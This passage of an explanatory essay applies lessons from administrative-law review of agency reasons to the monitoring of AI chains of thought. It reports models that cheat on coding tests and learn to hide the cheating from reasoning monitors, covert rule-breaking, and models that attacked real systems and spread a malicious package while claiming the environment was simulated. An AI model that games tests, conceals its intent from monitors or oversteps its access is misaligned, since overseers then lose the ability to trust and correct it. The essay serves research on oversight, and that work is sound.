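Li and colleagues found some support for mixing reviewers when they replaced two of their three OpenAI jurors with models from Anthropic and Google. On the simpler question of whether an analysis was fully correct, the jury's accuracy rose from 66% to 71% for one model's work and from 74% to 82% for another's. They treat the comparison as exploratory, and the Google model often failed to return a usable vote. The court studies also suggest that mixing helps, since voting was most political on panels where one party had appointed every judge.

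Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing versions of these methods are enough to judge whether an AI is safe. Splitting up a question leaves smaller judgments that experts may still disagree on, such as how much one experiment should count. The methods also lack a good way to combine answers that share the same assumptions.

An opponent who only reads the memo is no better than the auditor at telling whether the stated reasons led to the recommendation. But supplier B has an incentive to ask for a rerun, for example with its own price cut by a fifth and its delivery time halved. If the system still recommends A, B has good evidence that price and delivery did not determine the recommendation.

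## Does demanding reasons improve decisions or only the explanations?

Suppose the hospital gives glove purchasing to a human buyer and tells her that an auditor will read every memo. She might compare the tear rates more carefully before choosing. Or she might still pick supplier A to please the manager and just spend longer on the memo. The memos would improve either way, so the hospital couldn't tell from them whether its purchasing had improved. It would need to measure the decisions separately, for example by tracking how often supplier A wins close contests.

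### People who expect to explain themselves

In 1983 the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave people mixed evidence about a murder case, in different orders, and asked for a verdict. People who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first, but those who knew from the start that they would have to justify it did not. Telling people only after they had read the evidence did not reduce the bias.

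Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and found that people think most carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people decided than about the result. If people know what the audience thinks, many agree with it to save effort. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for arguments in their own defence.

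Accountability can make judgment worse even when people are trying hard. Tetlock and Richard Boettger found that irrelevant details swayed people more when they had to justify their predictions, apparently because they tried to use all the information they were given.

The buyer's memo therefore helps most if she knows about the audit before she sees the quotes and doesn't know which supplier the auditor prefers. If the purchasing manager is the auditor, the memo may make matters worse.

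### What review does to agencies

The legal scholar Mark Seidenfeld applied this research to hard look review in 2002 and largely supported the practice. Agency staff work under conditions close to those in which accountability improves thinking. They know from the start that a court may examine their rule, but they can't know which judges will hear the case, and those judges will mostly ask how the agency reasoned.

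A demand for reasons is more likely to improve the decisions of staff who develop a rule than those of a political appointee who arrives with a conclusion. Wilbur Ross wanted the citizenship question on the census before anyone had written a justification for it, so his policy director had to look for one. Judges are also generalists, and an agency may find it easier to impress them than to satisfy an expert.

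In a 1990 study of federal appeals, Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found that challengers eventually won major changes in about 40% of the cases that courts sent back to agencies. Justice Black's prediction in *Chenery*, that the agency would simply use more words, therefore doesn't hold as a general rule, though most of the remanded cases ended without a major change. Some of the agencies in those cases may have been right the first time, and some of the changes in the others may have been for the worse, so the 40% figure doesn't measure how often review improves decisions. Schuck and Elliott also could not count the decisions that officials made more carefully because they expected a lawsuit, or the rules that officials never started.

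Critics think the second group is large. Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that courts and other reviewers had made rulemaking so laborious that it was "ossifying". Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst had already traced an example at the auto safety agency from *State Farm*. After losing in court in the 1970s, the agency shifted from writing safety standards towards recalling defective cars, which was easier to defend. If Mashaw and Harfst are right about the cause, the demand for reasons steered the agency towards decisions that needed less explaining.

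Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the general claim on several decades of Department of the Interior rules and found little evidence that procedure had seriously reduced their number or speed. Many of those rules were routine, though, and the burden probably falls hardest on the few that someone is sure to challenge. Caputo calls this burden a "scrutability tax" of delay, cost and defensive documentation. The preamble to the fine-particle standard, for example, was supposed to be a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, but it ran to 200 pages. Its length doesn't show how much of the work behind it was defensive, and some of those pages may record analysis that the agency would otherwise have skipped.

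### When the reward depends on the reasoning

A developer can change a model much more directly than a court can change an official. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and if the score depends partly on the chain of thought, training will change the chain of thought. Whether training also changes the behaviour depends on which change raises the score more.

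Suppose a model earns 1 point for writing a program that passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, while cheating always passes. The developer adds a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and cancels the reward for any cheating it finds. The monitor catches 90% of the cheats that the model discusses openly and 10% of those it doesn't mention. The table below shows the average rewards. Its last column is for a developer who also checks the program itself and catches 70% of cheats that way.

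| Strategy | No monitor | Monitor reads the reasoning | Monitor plus a check of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cheat and discuss it | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Cheat silently | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The model gains nothing by keeping quiet about cheating unless the monitor is in place. With the monitor, cheating silently is by far its best strategy, because the model is penalized only when its words reveal the cheating. This is true even if the developer meant to punish the cheating and not the words. Honest work becomes the best strategy only once the developer can catch cheating without relying on the model's own account of it.

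Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in 2025. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks where it could cheat, for example by making a program exit before the tests ran. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the model's actions. They then made the reward depend on the monitor's verdict. A little of this training helped, but with more of it the model kept cheating and stopped writing about it, and the monitor caught almost nothing. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite this result as a general warning that penalizing what a model writes creates pressure to hide an intention instead of dropping it.

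### Google's accidental penalty

Google later found the same pattern in one of its own training runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported that the company had accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

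During training, the words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took but failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 by the end. Those the model didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned fell only from 888 to about 801. The vocabulary therefore shrank much faster than the number of open admissions. The model may have used fewer of the telltale words each time, or may have stopped raising shortcuts that it didn't go on to take. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved when it was getting worse.

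In a comparable run at Google, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model's talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. It is less clear that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, since models often learn to take more of them during ordinary training. This was one small run, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

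### OpenAI's accidental grading

OpenAI made a similar mistake in 2026 and found no clear damage. Using a new system to scan its past training runs, it discovered that some graders could read the chains of thought of the models they were scoring. This affected 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to outside researchers at Redwood Research, who published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review adds that Anthropic had exposed chains of thought to graders in 8% of training episodes for three of its models, including Claude Mythos.

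OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence that the mistake did little harm. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders that couldn't see it agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. The models' scores on a general test of monitorability also changed little during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

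Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or about 15 in every million attempts overall, and the grader marked it down only in those cases. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without changing what else it wrote, and a general monitorability score would not move. The comparison of graders couldn't rule this out either, because differently worded graders might disagree 3% of the time anyway, which would hide an effect of 1%. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or something similarly worrying at perhaps 3%.

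The results of the two accidents are compatible. Google's penalty targeted a behaviour that the model regularly discussed, while OpenAI's graders had access to the reasoning but seem to have used it little. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately graded reasoning, nearly all with more affected samples than any of the released models had. Various properties of the text did not change. The reviewer found this convincing for those properties but noted that other properties, such as whether a model occasionally mentions a bad aim, could change at a different speed.

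### Teaching a model to reason about rules

Training on written reasoning can also improve behaviour. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, developers give a model written safety rules and have it reason about them while answering requests. They keep the good examples and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and answers without seeing the rules. In a second stage, a grader that can see the rules rewards good answers. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from this grader to avoid encouraging the model to write deceptive reasoning.

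In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, used a version of this training against covert misbehaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Across their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%, so the training improved the model's behaviour and not only its explanations. But the trained model also wrote more often that it might be in a test, and when the researchers altered that part of its reasoning, the rate of misbehaviour changed too. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the model suspecting that someone is watching, as it might for the hospital's buyer.

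The first stage shapes the text directly, which could teach a model to sound principled whatever it does. But the method is promising because the developers then measured the behaviour separately, in situations where an unprincipled model had something to gain.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

A different approach rewards a model for describing its behaviour accurately, whether or not the behaviour is good. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Peter Hase and Christopher Potts adapt the hint experiment for training, using cues such as a Stanford professor's opinion. A second model reads the reasoning written with the cue and predicts what the first model will answer without the cue. If the prediction is right, they treat the reasoning as faithful and train the first model to write more like it. If the prediction is wrong, the first model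 rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and they train on the new version if it leads to a correct prediction.

A model could try to play safe by always confessing. Hase and Potts therefore use a score that combines two rates:

score = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

If a monitor catches 90% of the answers that the cue influenced and clears 80% of the rest, the score is about 85%. If the model reports the cue's influence every time, the monitor catches all the influenced answers but clears none of the rest, so the score is 0.

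The training raised the monitor's performance on planted cues by 35 percentage points. On more varied questions without planted cues, the second model's predictions improved by only 2 points. The benefit also did not extend to cues against an answer, although the model had learned to report the influence of cues in favor of one. This suggests that the model learned to report certain kinds of influence without becoming generally better at identifying the reasons for its answers. For the hospital, training on remarks like "The purchasing manager likes supplier A" might not help with "The purchasing manager can't stand supplier B".

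Hase and Potts did not try to stop the model from relying on cues, so a model that deferred to the professor before training may still do so afterwards. The intended result is better explanations without better decisions. Those explanations would still be useful to an auditor, who could see the manager's influence and remove it.

The planted cues are a narrow kind of training material. *Would this change your answer?*, by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, instead drew its training material from an automated search of ordinary requests. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a function would return in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

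They trained models to answer yes-or-no questions about such edits to their own prompts. The models improved, including on requests from another source and on planted hints that the training had not included. Training the models to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and mixed results. Open-ended explanation is the more useful skill because it could point to a cause that nobody had thought to test, whereas anyone who already suspects the names can change them and rerun the model.

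These methods set the reward by comparing the text with measured behaviour, so a merely plausible explanation, of the kind reviewers tend to approve, is less likely to earn it. But this protects only against the gaps that the comparison covers. A model could describe its response to professors perfectly and still leave out a bias that no test includes.

### Judgment that does not fit into words

All of this assumes that a decision-maker with the right incentives could give its real reasons, which may not be true of some good judgment. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, searched through possible sequences of moves, which it could display. It also used a neural network, trained on a huge number of games, to estimate how promising each position was. If someone had demanded an argument for an estimate, the program could have picked out a few sequences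 that ended well. A viewer might have found them convincing, but they would have been examples chosen to agree with the estimate, so refuting them would have been a poor reason to distrust it.

People may also judge worse when they have to produce reasons. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Ratings from students who only tasted the jams correlated fairly well with the experts' rankings (0.55), but ratings from students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam hardly did (0.11). Wilson and Schooler thought the second group had focused on whatever was easy to put into words and then adjusted their preferences to match.

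An experienced buyer who distrusts supplier B's new gloves without knowing why is in a similar position. If the hospital insists on a reason, she may find a weak one, lose the argument and drop a sound judgment. The hospital could let her say instead that she can't explain it, and ask for evidence that her judgment is reliable. If she has made 40 such predictions and 30 came true, her view deserves weight. (The hospital should compare that with how often a simple rule would have been right.)

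An AI system can build up such a record much faster than a buyer. But the record excuses the system from giving reasons only where someone can score the results, and it doesn't help with rare disasters or with choices that depend on values. An excellent record on glove quality also wouldn't rule out the manager's influence in close contests.

### Reading reasons without rewarding them

Courts can't easily review officials' reasons without also rewarding the ones that pass. Officials remember which explanations survived review, and their lawyers draft the next one accordingly. But reading a model's chains of thought doesn't change its weights, so an overseer can read any number of them without teaching the model anything, as long as the overseer's judgments aren't used to train it.

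This makes monitoring useful as an alarm. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. An alarm can stop an action and alert a person to investigate without anyone lowering the model's reward for the text that triggered it.

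The difficulty is in fixing the model afterwards. If the reasoning contains "PM pref = A, go A", the hospital can delete the manager's sentence. A developer who finds cheating can repair the tests that made it possible, or write a check that detects it in the finished program. Penalizing attempts in which the model admits to cheating would be quicker, but would restore the incentive in the table's middle column.

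Some feedback is harder to avoid. A company that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the cleanest reasoning has selected partly for good behaviour and partly for leaving bad behaviour out of the reasoning, even though it never graded a chain of thought during training. Redwood Research describes two other ways that training can indirectly affect reasoning. Rewards for a model's final answers can also change how it reasons. Howe and Carroll's model, for instance, learned to write strained justifications although the reward depended only on its answers. A model trained on an earlier model's outputs may also learn to omit the same kinds of things. The reviewer thinks these indirect effects could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, and warns against focusing too much on banning training on chains of thought.

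A developer can check for such effects by planting an influence, as in the hint experiments, and measuring how often the model's explanations mention it before and after each stage of training. If they mention it less often while the influence stays just as strong, the training has taught the model to leave it out. The developer has to keep this measurement out of the reward as well, or the model may learn to mention only the planted influences.

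## Schemes that use both kinds of review

An overseer can also combine the two approaches by reading the reasoning in every case and inspecting the system for what the text leaves out. Anthropic ended up doing this in 2026, after its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Its evidence was that they regularly wrote this in their chains of thought.

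By September the company had changed its mind, especially about Claude Mythos 5. That model had published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Investigators reran the model from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved almost the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

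The investigators also showed single pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Readings of the activations weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on. It also regretted making strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Reading the chain of thought had given investigators a quick first answer and a claim to test, but most of the correction came from the reruns.

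### Deference to audit

Caputo proposes that when a US agency uses AI, a court should ask whether the agency properly audited its system. The court could instead ask the agency to explain each AI-assisted decision, but he thinks this invites after-the-fact rationalization and proves only that the agency can give a plausible explanation.

The agency would keep a "model and system dossier" as part of the administrative record. The dossier would cover what the system decides, how much say a person has in the decision, where the system's data came from, how well it performs for different groups, how testers tried to break it, and how the agency will detect drift. It would also list the explanations the system can produce, with their known limits, and log every change. A system that recommends denying disability benefits would need more extensive documentation than one that sorts mail.

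An agency that does all this and gets independent verification earns a presumption that the technical side of its decision is reasonable. Challengers can rebut it by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests missed, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general. The auditors who do the verification would come from the agency itself, from outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office (Congress's watchdog) and, for high-impact systems, from a central reviewer.

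An audit covers one version of a system and may be out of date after the next update. Caputo would therefore require the agency to revise the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects whenever an update materially changes the outcomes, the factors behind them, the groups affected or the model's basic design. Suppose a retrained model still approves 60% of disability claims but now relies on medical evidence instead of work history. Claimants now need to send in different evidence, but the change doesn't show up in the approval rate.

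He suggests detecting such a shift by running both versions on the same test cases and comparing their activations. But almost any retraining will alter some activations, so the auditor would still have to work out which differences matter. A more direct test would be to edit the work history in each test file and count how many decisions flip.

Courts would still be reviewing procedure under this scheme, which Caputo admits is an odd remedy in an article partly about how procedure stifles government. In its defence, he hopes that audit costs will grow more slowly than the systems' complexity, because auditors can reuse automated tests on other systems. For example, if one audit costs $200,000, auditing a system ten times as complex might cost $400,000 rather than $2 million. If costs instead rise in proportion to complexity, his proposal fails by his own standard, and the dossier only adds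 paperwork.

Applying this test would first require an agreed measure of complexity. It would also require checking the audits' quality, because a cheap audit would meet the cost criterion even if it missed the bias.

### Marking the untested links

An audit report can claim too much, just as a memo can. Li and colleagues want every claim about overseeing a chain of thought to carry a short "licensing statement" that names the property claimed, the tier of access, the material examined, and the links between the model and the monitor that the claim depends on. Whoever makes the claim marks each link as supported, unsupported (tested, but the evidence fell short) or assumed. A claim is licensed if evidence supports every link it needs, conditionally licensed if it also relies on assumed links, and unlicensed if any link it needs is unsupported.

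Their example is a university that audits a tutoring assistant for deference to false claims of authority. The evidence comes from their own experiment with the Stanford professor's opinion.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From the computation to the written reasoning | Unsupported | The reasoning mentions the professor in 73% of cases, but the tests did not establish that it reflects the computation. |
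| From the written reasoning to the answer | Assumed | Nobody edited the reasoning to see whether the answer would change. |
| From the reasoning and answer to the monitor's verdict | Supported | The monitor was right in all 22 cases. |

The university may therefore use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases. It must not present the reasoning to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answer. Until someone tests whether the answers rest on the stated reasoning, the university may assume only provisionally that they do.

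"Similar cases" here covers only cases where the monitor had the answer key, and students often ask a tutor questions without one. Someone can still choose an easy test under this format, although the format makes such a gap easier to spot.

### Five conditions for useful monitoring

Davies and Bearman ask what AI developers should publish so that outsiders can tell whether reading chains of thought still works. They set out five conditions and match each with a disclosure, chosen from 21 candidates:

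- The model needs a chain of thought for complex reasoning. Developers would give qualified outsiders the raw text and relevant details of the model's architecture.
- People can read the text. Developers would publish an average legibility score from 0 to 4.
- The text reflects the computation. Developers would publish results from several kinds of test, such as planting cues, damaging steps and rewording the text to check for hidden codes.
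- The monitor catches harmful behaviour. Developers would report the share of harmful acts that get past it.
- Reading the text adds something to watching what the model does. Developers would compare monitors that see only actions, only reasoning, or both.

The architecture matters because a model could keep writing a chain of thought while doing more of its reasoning outside it. Press reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra has a looped design that allows this, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reports.

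Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three had fully disclosed the fifth item and partly disclosed the other four. Partial disclosure typically meant that a company had reported on only one domain or method, or had released summaries instead of raw data. Even on the fifth item, the companies used different tasks and measures, so readers can't easily rank them.

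Some of this comes from the framework itself, which leaves the choice of test to developers. This is partly to stop them from tuning their models to a fixed benchmark, but it also means a developer could choose the test on which its model looks best. Davies and Bearman want someone to repeat the audit with deeper access than public documents allow. Companies have already set a precedent by sharing raw chains of thought with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

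Disclosure alone may also change little. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor, drew heavy scrutiny for it and released the model anyway. It did add monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which it said required significant computing power.

### A threshold for inspection

Courts judge an agency's stated reasons unless a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith. An overseer of AI could likewise review the reasoning by default and inspect the system when the evidence passes a threshold set in advance. Reading the reasoning is a sensible default because it takes little work, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

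In the hospital's case, 975 of 1,000 chains of thought were clean, and the manager's preference had affected 75 of those decisions, or 7.7%. Now give the hospital a probe that raises an alarm for 80% of affected decisions and 5% of unaffected ones. Among the 975, it rightly flags 60 of the 75 affected decisions and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. An alarm therefore raises the probability that the preference affected a decision from 7.7% to about 57% (60 in 105). If the probe stays quiet, the probability falls to 1.7% (15 in 870). The general rule is:

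odds after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

Here that gives 75/900 × 0.80/0.05 ≈ 1.33, or odds of four to three.

Because 45 of the 105 alarms are false, an alarm is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that an order was improper. The right threshold for investigating depends on costs. If an investigation costs $100 in staff time and catching an improper order saves $500, the hospital should investigate whenever the probability that the order is improper is above 20%. It would then investigate the 105 alarms and the 25 chains of thought that admit the preference. Those 130 investigations would cover 85 of the 100 affected decisions for $13,000, whereas investigating all 1,000 decisions would cost $100,000.

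The calculation assumes the two checks are independent, meaning the probe works equally well whether or not the text mentions the manager. If the 80% is a true average over the hospital's own affected decisions, the result changes little when this assumption is false. Even if the probe caught all 25 cases in which the text mentions the manager, it would have to catch 55 of the other 75 to average 80%, and an alarm would still mean a 55% probability.

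The results would be worse if the hospital had measured the 80% detection rate on the wrong cases. Building the probe requires labelled examples, and the easiest to label are those where the model writes that the manager's preference decided the matter. Suppose the probe catches only 20% of the silent cases. The probability that the preference decided the matter is then 25% (15 in 60) after an alarm and 6.6% without one, which is only slightly lower than before the probe was used. If the probe flags only 5% of the silent cases, the same rate as for unaffected decisions, an alarm doesn't change the probability at all.

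Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested probes on silent cases. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with hints and kept only the responses that didn't mention the hint. When a model picked the hinted answer, the probe had to determine whether the model would have picked it without the hint. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning beat GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the whole text, though by a smaller margin for one of the three models. A probe applied before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano.

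A better reader might have narrowed the gap, and the researchers trained their probes on hints they had planted themselves. The hospital's figures also look optimistic next to the study's results. The early probes scored between 65% and 82% at distinguishing responses that would switch to the hinted answer from all other responses. This score is the chance that a probe ranks a random affected case above a random unaffected one, so guessing would score 50%. A probe with the hospital's 80% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate would normally score at least 87%.

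### Other triggers, and the gloves again

Many useful triggers require no access to activations. The hospital could decide to inspect the system when:

- the recommendation changes with something irrelevant, such as the order of the quotes or the suppliers' names
- one supplier wins far more close contests than chance would explain
- two memos apply contradictory standards
- the chain of thought is empty, or much shorter than usual for a decision of that difficulty
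- a small monitor changes its verdict after reading the reasoning
- the vendor updates the model
- the losing supplier complains and points to specific evidence.

Suppose the hospital adopts the whole scheme, which starts with a short dossier that includes the system's instructions. Someone reading the dossier might spot the sentence about the purchasing manager before the first order. If nobody does, the memos go through ordinary review and look fine. After two months, though, supplier A has won 31 of 40 close contests. If each supplier were equally likely to win, the chance of A winning 31 or more would be about 1 in 2,900.

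That meets the threshold, so the auditor reruns the 31 orders without the manager's sentence. If 14 of them switch to B, the sentence was the cause, and the hospital deletes it and reconsiders those orders. If none switch, the auditor replaces the suppliers' names with letters, in case the model learned to favor a brand in training. Studying the model's activations is necessary only if that fails too. It is the most expensive step, and the hospital may be unable to take it because commercial providers don't give customers the activations. The hospital would need a contract that lets an outside auditor examine the model or obliges the vendor to run the probe. Caputo recommends that agencies write audit rights into their contracts for the same reason.

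Afterwards the hospital could say that the manager's sentence no longer affects the orders. But it would not have tested whether the memos give the system's real reasons, so it could not claim that they do.

### When both checks miss the same thing

Two checks protect the hospital much less if they fail in the same cases. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always coincide.

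Reading text and reading activations could reveal much of the same information. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) shows that an ideal monitor with access to the activations can outperform an ideal reader of the text only to the extent that the activations hold relevant information the text lacks. In their security study, Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model's reasoning included steps such as identifying a vulnerability, and classifiers that saw only the text did about as well. But the researchers had defined the labels by what the text contained, so this result provides little evidence about influences the text omits. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested for such influences directly and found that the activations did add some information.

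A sincere rationalization is harder to catch. If a model's internal state represents its surroundings as simulated, its text and activations will match, and a probe for deception will not detect a problem. There was only weak evidence that Claude Mythos 5 privately doubted its own account. The clearer sign of bias was that fresh copies interpreted the same evidence differently. Anthropic also found that a new chain-of-thought monitor would have missed this incident, because the model's reasoning would have led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. The company's live blocking monitors, however, reliably caught the behaviour.

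The best reply is to add a check that relies on neither the text nor the activations, such as a rerun with one fact changed. Dung and Mai judge that interpretability methods have different weaknesses from other alignment techniques, which is a reason to include them. But they base this on argument rather than measurement, and they think a model that learned to deceive early in training might fool these methods too. The hospital can measure how often both reviews miss the same influence by planting one, collecting the cases where the text omits it, and counting how many of those the probe also misses.

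### Waiting for suspicion

Judges can reasonably wait for signs of bad faith because one official makes a limited number of decisions. Suppose a purchasing system shared by 100 hospitals makes 10,000 decisions a day. If suspicion takes a month to build and an improper factor affects 10% of decisions, it will have affected about 30,000 before anyone investigates. Undoing them can be difficult. Caputo notes that setting aside every determination by a flawed benefits system could affect millions of people, including many whose cases were not affected by the flaw.

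Suspicion may also come very late. One of the four incidents Anthropic disclosed happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found no other cases as serious.

An overseer can avoid most of this delay by inspecting some decisions at random, without waiting for grounds for suspicion. If the probe checks every fiftieth decision, each check has an 8% chance of catching the improper factor (10% × 80%), so 36 checks give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. At 10,000 decisions a day, those 36 checks take less than five hours. A few of the alarms will be false, so someone has to verify each alarm with reruns.

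Probes may need little enough computing power to run on every decision. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that they performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, while using far less computing power if the activations are already available. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using them on one of Google's models to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Only the more demanding work of tracing and rerunning would then depend on the threshold. The hospital would still need to know in advance which influences to build probes for.

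If an action could do serious harm immediately, the system has to stop it before anyone investigates. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Training on the inspector's findings

A probe can also stop being useful if developers train the model against it. Dung and Mai worry that combining interpretability methods with training could teach a model to deceive more effectively. Suppose the hospital's vendor penalizes the model for every alarm, and alarms on clean chains of thought fall from 105 to about 50, roughly the number of false alarms an unbiased system would produce. The training may have removed the favouritism, or it may only have taught the model to represent the manager's preference in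 a way the probe can't read. The auditor can find out which by deleting the manager's sentence and rerunning the orders. If as many recommendations switch as before the training, the favouritism remains and the probe no longer detects it.

As with chains of thought, developers can fix the cause of an alarm without penalizing the model for setting it off. They can also keep a second probe and a set of reruns out of training, though these also become less reliable if developers use them to choose between versions of a model. If each of 20 retrained versions has an independent 5% chance of passing the second probe by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. A developer who releases whichever version passes may well release that one.
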